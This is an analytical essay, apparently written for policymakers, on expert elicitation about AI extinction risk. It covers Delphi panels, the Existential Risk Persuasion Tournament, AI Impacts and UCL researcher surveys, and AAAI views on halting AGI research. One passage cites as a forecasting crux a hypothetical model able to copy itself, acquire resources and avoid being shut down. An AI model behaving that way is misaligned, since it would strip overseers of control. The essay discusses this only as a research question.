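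A move to the middle is the hardest change to interpret. Suppose the panel of five 2s and five 8s answers again and produces ten 5s. All ten panellists may have been swayed by the other side's argument, which would make the panel more ambivalent and better informed. They may equally have given up and settled on the midpoint. The organiser can find out with little effort by asking everyone who changed an answer why they did so. They may have revised their view of the facts, the weight they gave to some benefit or harm, or their understanding of the question, or they may only have wanted to be nearer the group. People won't always admit to that last reason, but a panellist who moved from 2 to 5 and can't name a single argument for the change has more or less admitted it.

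### Does agreement mean accuracy?

To test whether revision makes a panel's answers more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports a series of RAND experiments, run largely with students, that asked about facts found in an almanac. The groups produced about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. Face-to-face discussion made the group's estimate worse more often than better, while anonymous feedback did the reverse.

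Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the later evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi panels were more accurate than an average of people who answered once, without interacting, in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two.

These results support using Delphi in place of a committee meeting, but they are much weaker evidence that a panel that agrees is right. In the studies that favour Delphi, somebody could look up the answer or wait for it, and the participants usually had some relevant knowledge to share. When nobody on the panel has such knowledge, the answers can still converge, because people move towards a median whatever it is based on. Ten AI researchers who have all read the same three essays about extinction may agree closely after two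 rounds without anyone having contributed independent evidence.

The most thorough attack on the Delphi method was Harold Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published. Sackman judged Delphi studies by the standards psychologists apply to tests and questionnaires, and found that the studies failed most of them. Organisers chose "experts" without using a rule that others could repeat, and rarely checked whether another panel would give the same answers. In many cases, the opinions of experts and laypeople were indistinguishable. Sackman also argued that organisers largely manufactured the agreement by telling people what the majority thought and then asking them to reconsider. He concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and unvalidated, and that properly designed questionnaires should replace it except as an informal way of generating ideas.

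In his reply, *Scientific inquiry or political critique?* (1975), Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were bad but denied that this condemned the method, any more than a badly worded survey condemns surveys. Joseph Coates's *In defense of Delphi* (1975) went further, arguing that Sackman had misunderstood the method by treating it as a measuring instrument, when its purpose was to help people deliberate about problems that lack adequate models or data.

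Goldschmidt's reply is fair, and later researchers did the controlled experiments that Sackman had found missing. Coates's reply concedes more than it seems to, because if a Delphi panel is an aid to deliberation, its product is the arguments it brings out, and its organisers can't also present "82 percent agreed" as a measurement of how dangerous something is. The evidence mostly supports Sackman on manufactured agreement, since majorities do pull people towards wrong answers. A panel's consensus should persuade a minister only as much as its written reasons would on their own.

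### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

Murray Turoff, who edited the 1975 collection with Harold Linstone, had already designed the policy Delphi, which is meant to produce the strongest possible opposing views on a policy question, with the evidence for each, rather than consensus. Turoff thought such questions have no experts, only informed advocates and referees. A panel on a halt to AI research would therefore need members from more than one side, including chip makers, safety researchers, doctors hoping for new drugs and people who have inspected weapons factories.

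Turoff's chapter in Linstone and Turoff sets out the steps. The organiser and the panel first define the issue and list the options, including ones that no panellist favours. Panellists then rate the options. The organiser finds the items on which they differ most, asks for their reasons, and circulates those reasons for the panel to evaluate. Finally, everyone rates the options again. It is acceptable for the second ratings to be as divided as the first if the panellists now know why they disagree.

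Panellists rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility. They also rate the importance of each argument, and how confident they are that the factual claims behind it are true. For a national halt on AI research, the ratings of two imaginary panellists might look like this:

| | Panellist 1 | Panellist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A national halt is desirable | Very desirable | Undesirable |
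| A national halt is feasible | Definitely infeasible | Definitely feasible |
| "A halt would delay new medicines": importance | Very important | Very important |
| "A halt would delay new medicines": confidence | Certain | Certain |

On a single scale of support, both panellists might tick "somewhat against", the first because they think a halt would never work and the second because they think it would. They agree completely about the medicines, so the organiser should next ask the first panellist about enforcement rather than waste time on patients.

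Turoff's scales have four points and omit the neutral midpoint, which torn and indifferent people both choose on ordinary scales. Panellists may always answer "no judgment", and those with nothing to say can leave an item blank. A torn expert can rate an argument for a halt and an argument against it as equally important, and the organiser will see both ratings.

A policy Delphi takes far more of everyone's time than a survey, and a torn expert who has to choose between "desirable" and "undesirable" may pick one almost at random. An organiser who looks for strong opposing views will also find them, so the result can't show how common each view is in the field. Still, of the methods discussed so far, it is the best suited to discovering what is behind a mixed answer, because the organisers use the next round to ask about the spread of answers instead of trying to reduce it, as they would in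 a conventional Delphi.

### Panels on AI that hardly moved

Panels on AI risk have mostly borrowed parts of the Delphi procedure without its search for consensus. In the 2025 workshop on AI and malware described in the previous section, the experts did not have to agree. Pooling group A's 58 percent with group B's 33 gives about 48 percent, which matches neither group. The researchers preserved the disagreement by reporting the groups separately.

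The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger exercise that ran from June to October 2022, tested whether argument can bring people closer to agreement about extinction. Hadshar describes its design. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered alone at first, then worked in teams in the later of its four stages. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100, the organisers scored the long-range ones partly on how well each person predicted the other participants' answers.

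Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change the forecasts of either AI experts or superforecasters. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent.

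Karger and colleagues suggest that participants did not revise their forecasts because they were looking for support for what they already believed instead of methodically weighing evidence. Such people, they argue, are especially unlikely to move when no result will embarrass them in their lifetime. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were. The first of these findings is weak evidence, because somebody who honestly believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

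Several participants gave more mundane explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. One said that teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then he or she had forgotten the reasoning behind the original forecast. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. A reader pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been an unusual group.

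### Eight weeks of closer argument

The institute answered many of these objections in a follow-up in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, met eleven "concerned" participants, mainly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls.

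| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The two groups' median estimates moved slightly closer together. Both groups' mean estimates fell, but the concerned group's mean remained about 52 times the sceptics' mean. Whether the groups converged therefore depends on whether we compare medians or means.

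Most of the changes in estimates had little to do with the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60 to 30 percent, gave a similar reason: governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 that spring. A researcher who saw only the two sets of estimates could easily have concluded that the sceptics had persuaded them.

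Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The first was that the two sides had not understood each other. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did, which is moderate evidence against this explanation. But a few participants still complained of being misunderstood, and summarising an argument is easier than appreciating its strength. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

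The second explanation was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. To test it, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and should change people's estimates for 2100. Participants forecast 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

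That effect is small, but arithmetic limits how large it could be. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can't think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later arriving at 1 percent, because a tenth of 1 percent is 0.1 percent. According to Karger, the sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1 percent chance and said it would raise their estimate to about 1 percent. They were willing to raise their estimates tenfold but didn't expect to see the evidence that would lead them to do it.

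The evidence was better for the third and fourth explanations, that the groups had different long-run expectations and different general worldviews. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the concerned group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. A comment thread or the previous round's median is unlikely to shift either of these beliefs.

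Opponents in other adversarial collaborations don't often abandon their positions either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent described some change of belief, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent said it was complicated, often because they had learned when each side's theory held. The AI groups had also been chosen for how strongly they disagreed, so a panel of less committed experts might have changed their views more.

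Later events have not shown whether the experts or the superforecasters should have revised their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong ...* scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers were known by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an 8.6 percent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 percent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no relation to how likely they thought extinction was.

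The two sides agreed more about what to do. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters. In the later project, one sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60 percent of humanity would die was 1 percent or 25 percent, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

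## What AI researchers say about catastrophic risk, and the criticism

A minister can't tell from the 22 people who argued about AI risk for eight weeks how common their views are among AI researchers. That takes a survey. The usual reference point is the one that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people, which made it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version under the same title in 2025.

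### Three ways of asking about extinction

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. Fifteen percent took part.

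To keep the survey short, the researchers gave most questions to random subsets of respondents. Nearly everyone answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
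| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the question's wording, 41 to 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

The third wording produced the highest figures, even though the event it describes is only part of the first. If humanity dies out because it can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction. People were randomly assigned to the questions, and the 3.2-point gap between the two means would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The 2022 survey found the same pattern. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A story with a stated mechanism can seem more likely than a vaguer one that includes it.

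Many newspapers said the survey showed that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But a researcher who expects machines to make all important decisions while people live on in comfort might answer 30 percent and still think extinction very unlikely. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace published in October 2025, acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. Some respondents' written comments suggest it was a small part.

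The *FAQ* also explains that only 655 people answered the question with the 100-year limit because the rest received one of the other two wordings. Some critics had wrongly concluded from that number that most respondents skipped the subject. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

### Optimists who fear catastrophe

For another question, all respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A researcher might give 20 percent to extremely good, 40 to good, 15 to neutral, 15 to bad and 10 to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues would count this person as a net optimist, because the good outcomes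 total 60 percent and the bad ones 25.

By this measure, 68 percent of respondents were net optimists, but 48 percent of the optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Of all respondents, 64 percent gave some probability to both extremes.

Multiplying the first two figures shows that about a third of all respondents were optimists who saw at least a 5 percent chance of disaster. These optimists made up more than half of the respondents who saw such a chance. So a minister who hears a researcher warn of catastrophe can't infer that the researcher expects AI to turn out badly.

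These answers show uncertainty rather than ambivalence. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues that comes closer to measuring ambivalence. Bao and colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists about AI's risks and benefits separately, and classified 41 percent as ambivalent because they saw both as high. Only 0.2 percent were indifferent. Among the public, 21 percent were ambivalent and 3 percent indifferent. An AI scientist who ticks the middle of a scale is therefore unlikely to be indifferent, although Bao and colleagues also classified 29 percent of the scientists as "ambiguous".

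### Asking for a year or for a probability

The urgency of a halt depends partly on how soon researchers expect very capable AI, and their answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. They asked the other half how likely it was to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

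Respondents who were asked to name the year for a given probability reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years, in about 2040. Those who were asked for the probability by a given year reached it after 34 years, in about 2057. The survey's published date of 2047 combines the two formats with equal weight, and Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. One possible reason for the gap is that naming the year of a 90 percent chance requires people to suppose the chance will get that high, while people giving a probability for 2043 can answer 10 percent.

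Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made an even bigger difference. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but the same chance that they could do every job only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The people asked about jobs had also first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have reminded them of difficulties. A minister who wanted to know how long there was to prepare could have taken either 24 years or 93 from the same survey.

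### Why only 3 percent named existential risk

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a survey and got a result that seems to contradict this. They invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

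Only 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology.

The 3.4 percent is somewhat too low as a count of people who fear losing control of AI, because separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). If no answer fell into more than one category, adding these to existential risk would give 12 percent, which is still a small minority. A researcher whose greatest fear is a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would presumably be counted under malicious use instead.

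The two surveys are compatible because they asked different questions. Suppose a researcher sees a 5 percent chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity and is certain that it is already spreading false news. If asked for one worry, she may well name false news, since it is happening now and she can picture what to do about it. Without changing her mind, she would be among the roughly half of AI Impacts' respondents who gave 5 percent or more, but not among the 3 percent at University College London.

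AI Impacts' own data support this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86 percent choosing "substantial" or "extreme", followed by manipulation of public opinion with 79 percent. When asked about concern instead of probability, these respondents ranked much the same things first as the London respondents did.

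A question that allows one answer also makes every worry look rare. If the 3.4 percent figure meant that researchers aren't worried about extinction, the same table would mean that nearly 90 percent aren't worried about malicious use. The open question is good evidence of what researchers think of first when unprompted, but it can't show what they would put second or how likely they think a catastrophe is. AI Impacts' questions have the opposite weakness, because they ask everyone for a probability, including people who would never have raised the subject.

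Expectations about the technology explain part of the difference among the London respondents, since people who don't expect a very powerful machine have little reason to fear one. Of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't.

### Does knowing the safety literature make researchers more worried?

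Researchers might also differ because some have never encountered the arguments for concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another was "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

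Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but 21 percent is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. People who knew more about it were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper on whether we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI. Fifteen percent of those who knew the idea of scalable oversight thought we can, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

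Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The data fit the reverse explanation equally well, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. About 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship programme that funded the study. They know the vocabulary and are far more worried than the rest of the sample. Because the correlation is weak, this small group could account for much of it. Repeating the calculation without them would be an easy check.

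In another experiment, Field asked participants to rate their agreement with the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one would expect the warnings to have had some effect, though a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing the literature.

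Some answers in the survey only seem to conflict. Forty-three percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. An expert may reasonably think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still guard against it.

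### Who answers and who doesn't

In all these surveys, most of the people invited didn't take part. AI Impacts got no response from 85 percent of the authors it contacted, and Field puts his response rate at about 10 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who began the survey, and the 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3 percent of the people they invited.

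A low response rate does not bias a survey's results if the people who answer hold the same views as those who don't. If their views differ, the resulting non-response bias can be large. Suppose 290 of 1,000 researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If a fifth of these worried researchers and a tenth of the others respond, the sample will contain 58 worried researchers and 71 others. About 45 percent of respondents will be worried, compared with 29 percent of all the researchers.

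Correcting for the same two-to-one difference in response would reduce the share of researchers who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance from 58 percent to 41, and the median would fall below 5 percent. AI Impacts' headline figure is therefore more fragile than its sample of thousands suggests, although even 41 percent would not be reassuring.

AI Impacts argues that a bias of this size is unlikely. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so sceptics did not quit in large numbers when they saw the extinction questions. Only 10 percent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many of them can have been safety campaigners.

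The researchers also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The figure was 66 percent for women, 69 percent for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84 percent for people in Asia. The median estimate for extinction was 10 percent among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5 percent among those from Europe or North America, so the result would probably have been higher if more people in Asia had responded.

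These checks compare careers and countries, and can't directly show whether non-respondents held different opinions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, says she ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email asking for more work. She suspected that most responses to surveys like this one come from junior people with less email, and the citation figures support her suspicion. The low response from industry matters more for a minister, because companies build the most powerful systems.

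### Loaded questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything, an assumption not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

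Dietterich's objection applies to the question about five outcomes but not to the three about extinction, which don't include that assumption. The medians were similar with and without it. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday problems, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Grace also argues more generally that at least one survey should ask AI researchers whether they think the technology could be disastrous, even if others ask about something else.

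Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. His criticism is fair, but more specific questions might not produce the lower estimates that critics expect. Of the three wordings, the only one that included a mechanism, human inability to control AI, had the highest median.

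Wording affects the results, as AI Impacts itself emphasises, so the objection is a good reason not to put much trust in any single percentage from the survey. But under every wording that AI Impacts tried, a large share of researchers did not dismiss the risk.

### Five percent from people who have barely thought about it

Dietterich also doubted that most people who answer such surveys analyse the risk carefully, and AI Impacts' best defence against the charge of selection bias gives him some support. To check whether worried researchers had inflated the result, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this." This group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

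Campaigners can't have produced that figure, so the check makes selection a less likely explanation. But if people who can't remember considering a question give the same answer as the whole sample, "5 percent" may be what many researchers write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", much as people write 50 percent when they have no idea. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the medians on the two extinction questions that AI Impacts had asked in both years stayed at exactly 5 and 10 percent. One might expect considered estimates to change a little when the machine seems so much nearer.

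AI Impacts reasonably replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants a whole number would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. It is responding to the stronger claim, which the "1 in X" experiment might suggest, that respondents who write 5 percent really mean something tiny.

People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 percent for extinction or disempowerment, so more thought was associated with slightly more concern. As Grace and colleagues point out, this could be because worried people think about it more. Their preprint also contains a much more dramatic comparison, but it is unreliable. In one table, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. In another, the same group's median for the same outcomes is 5 percent. These figures can't both be right, because if most of a group answer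 above 10 percent, the median must also be above 10 percent.

### A poor forecasting record and ageing figures

AI researchers are experts on AI but have no special training in forecasting, and their predictions have been unsteady. AI Impacts asked about 18 of the same milestones in 2016 and in its later surveys, and Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 of them to arrive later than the 2016 respondents had. AI progress then sped up, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a panel questioned in late 2025, reports that AI's scores on standard tests had outpaced what most forecasters expected in the near term.

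These errors are a good reason not to rely on the survey's dates. They are weaker evidence about its extinction figures, because forecasters' extinction estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had almost no relation to their accuracy on short-range questions.

AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The second, stronger reason is that a survey can refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, even if every respondent's percentage is wrong.

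The figures are also getting old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they don't seem to have appeared. The University College London answers date from mid-2024, although the paper came out in March 2026. In the meantime, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that a panel questioned in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a greater impact than it had expected nine months before. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work, but that support can't be converted into a probability of disaster.

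Prominent researchers' warnings have meanwhile become starker. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Such statements are important evidence of what particular experts believe, but they can't replace a new survey, because less worried researchers have little reason to issue a statement.

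### The surveyors' own interests

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that promotes effective altruism, paid for the 2023 survey. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and AI is one of its main concerns. Some researchers suspect that the funding influenced the questions. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any one funder because money for such work is easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents. Grace argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if the funding made AI Impacts feel obliged to introduce it.

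That reply addresses the idea that AI Impacts tilted the results to satisfy a sponsor, but not the simpler possibility that people who already think extinction is important will choose to ask about it. The same applies to their critics. O'Donovan and colleagues began with an interest in making AI more democratic, asked an open question about worries, and concluded that policymakers should spend less effort speculating about future risks. Even if both groups acted in good faith, their interests may have shaped what they could find.

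Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers, so other researchers can reanalyse the data and check for the cruder kinds of bias. But no reanalysis can show how people would have answered questions they weren't asked, which is the best reason for a minister to read surveys by people with different concerns.

### When everyone in the sample already worries

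A poll from February 2026 had a strongly selected sample. The organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field, to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers share their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent.

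Answers at the summit ranged from 5 to 95 percent, so the lowest published answer matched the median among AI researchers in 2023. The comparison is inexact because the summit's question covered every cause and only the period up to 2100. But people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and would have had little reason to attend. The organisers acknowledged this when they published the results.

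One critic also objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to a particular intellectual circle, that they had encouraged them to read memos by some of its most prominent members before polling them, and that the results were then presented as the agreement of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that the selection was fair for an event about existential risk, that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The organiser didn't have full data on this and accepted that the effect was real.

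The objection about briefing is most damaging to the finding that 73 percent of respondents wanted more resources for preventing a small group of people from using AI to seize power, because several popular memos had warned of this beforehand. A few memos are less likely to have moved anybody's estimate of the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 25, since eight weeks of argument had moved the sceptics and the concerned so little. The organisers could test for an effect by comparing people who answered before the memos went out with people who answered afterwards.

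## What AI researchers say about halting or slowing their field

A researcher's estimate of the risk from AI does not show whether they want the work to stop. The positions in surveys and public statements that address this directly are compatible, though they seem to conflict. In one survey, 70 percent of respondents opposed a halt to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. In another, more researchers disagreed than agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for tools that could slow AI down.

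### Opposing a halt, or doubting that one could work

The 70 percent figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its president, Francesca Rossi, brought together 24 experienced researchers to write about the future of the field, and the society surveyed its wider community on the same subjects. The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). Academics made up 67 percent and corporate researchers 19 percent, and about a fifth of all respondents were students.

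One question was about halting research aimed at AGI until people have a way to fully control such systems. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70 percent were opposed. But RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either don't support a halt or believe nobody could enforce one. Neither article gives separate shares for these two groups.

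Suppose 70 of 100 researchers say no to halting AGI research. If 45 of them want the research to continue, and the other 25 would gladly stop it but think a halt is unenforceable, then as many as 55 of the 100 might support a halt that governments could enforce. A minister who read only "70 percent oppose" would not know this. The remaining 30 can't all be counted as supporters either, since some may have had no opinion.

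"Until we can fully control it" is also a demanding condition. The question technically describes a pause, since research could resume once the condition was met, but a researcher who thinks full control is impossible would read it as a permanent ban. That reading is plausible, since AAAI calls today's methods of making AI do what people want "extremely brittle" and asks whether formal proof of a system's safety is hopeless in the age of neural networks. A researcher willing to stop work until inspectors could test for dangerous abilities might still answer no.

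The society also asked respondents to choose between two priorities. Seventy-seven percent put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23 percent chose AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47 percent put AGI second and opposed halting work on it. These views are consistent, since a researcher can consider AGI a lower priority and still want work on it to continue.

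Many opponents of a halt seem to want other kinds of restraint. The Decoder reports that 82 percent thought AGI built by private companies should be under public control. On the same assumption, at least 52 percent both wanted public control and opposed a halt.

Another possible reason for the opposition is that 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If AGI is far off, a halt today would prevent little harm and could delay useful work. The society could test this explanation by checking whether people who expected scaling to succeed were more likely to favour a halt.

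The 70 percent may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If only 31 percent answered the AGI questions too, that would be about 147 people, of whom about 103 opposed a halt. People who chose to answer the AGI questions probably had stronger views on AGI than those who skipped them.

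### Rejecting top speed

In their 2024 survey at University College London, O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew (2025) reports that 29 percent agreed and four in ten disagreed, which leaves about three in ten who did neither.

Tech Brew introduces this result with the words "Slow down", but someone can oppose moving as quickly as possible without wanting to go slower than now. The four in ten who disagreed could include people who like the current pace of AI, people who want it a little slower and people who want the research to stop. Some of those who agreed may have taken "as quickly as possible" to mean "as quickly as is safe".

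Other answers in the survey suggest that few respondents who rejected top speed strongly opposed AI. Eighty-seven percent of all respondents thought AI's benefits balanced or outweighed its risks, so at least 27 percent held that view and still rejected top speed. When asked for their greatest worry, only 1.6 percent named the speed of development, and 1 percent worried that progress might stall.

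The three in ten in the middle are probably not indifferent, since Luye Bao and colleagues classified so few AI scientists that way. They may be torn, or they may want different speeds for different kinds of AI. Respondents clearly favored more government funding for AI in healthcare and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. A researcher who wants faster progress on cancer and slower progress on weapons can't easily express both preferences in one answer about AI in general.

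In the survey, 51 percent of respondents thought AGI was inevitable, 24 percent disagreed, and 25 percent chose neither. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want development as quickly as possible, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. One explanation is that people who expect a very powerful technology see more to gain from it and more to fear. Another is that people who are sure AGI is coming may think a halt is useless because it would change only who builds it. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first full report on the survey, lists the sense that AGI is inevitable among its main findings.

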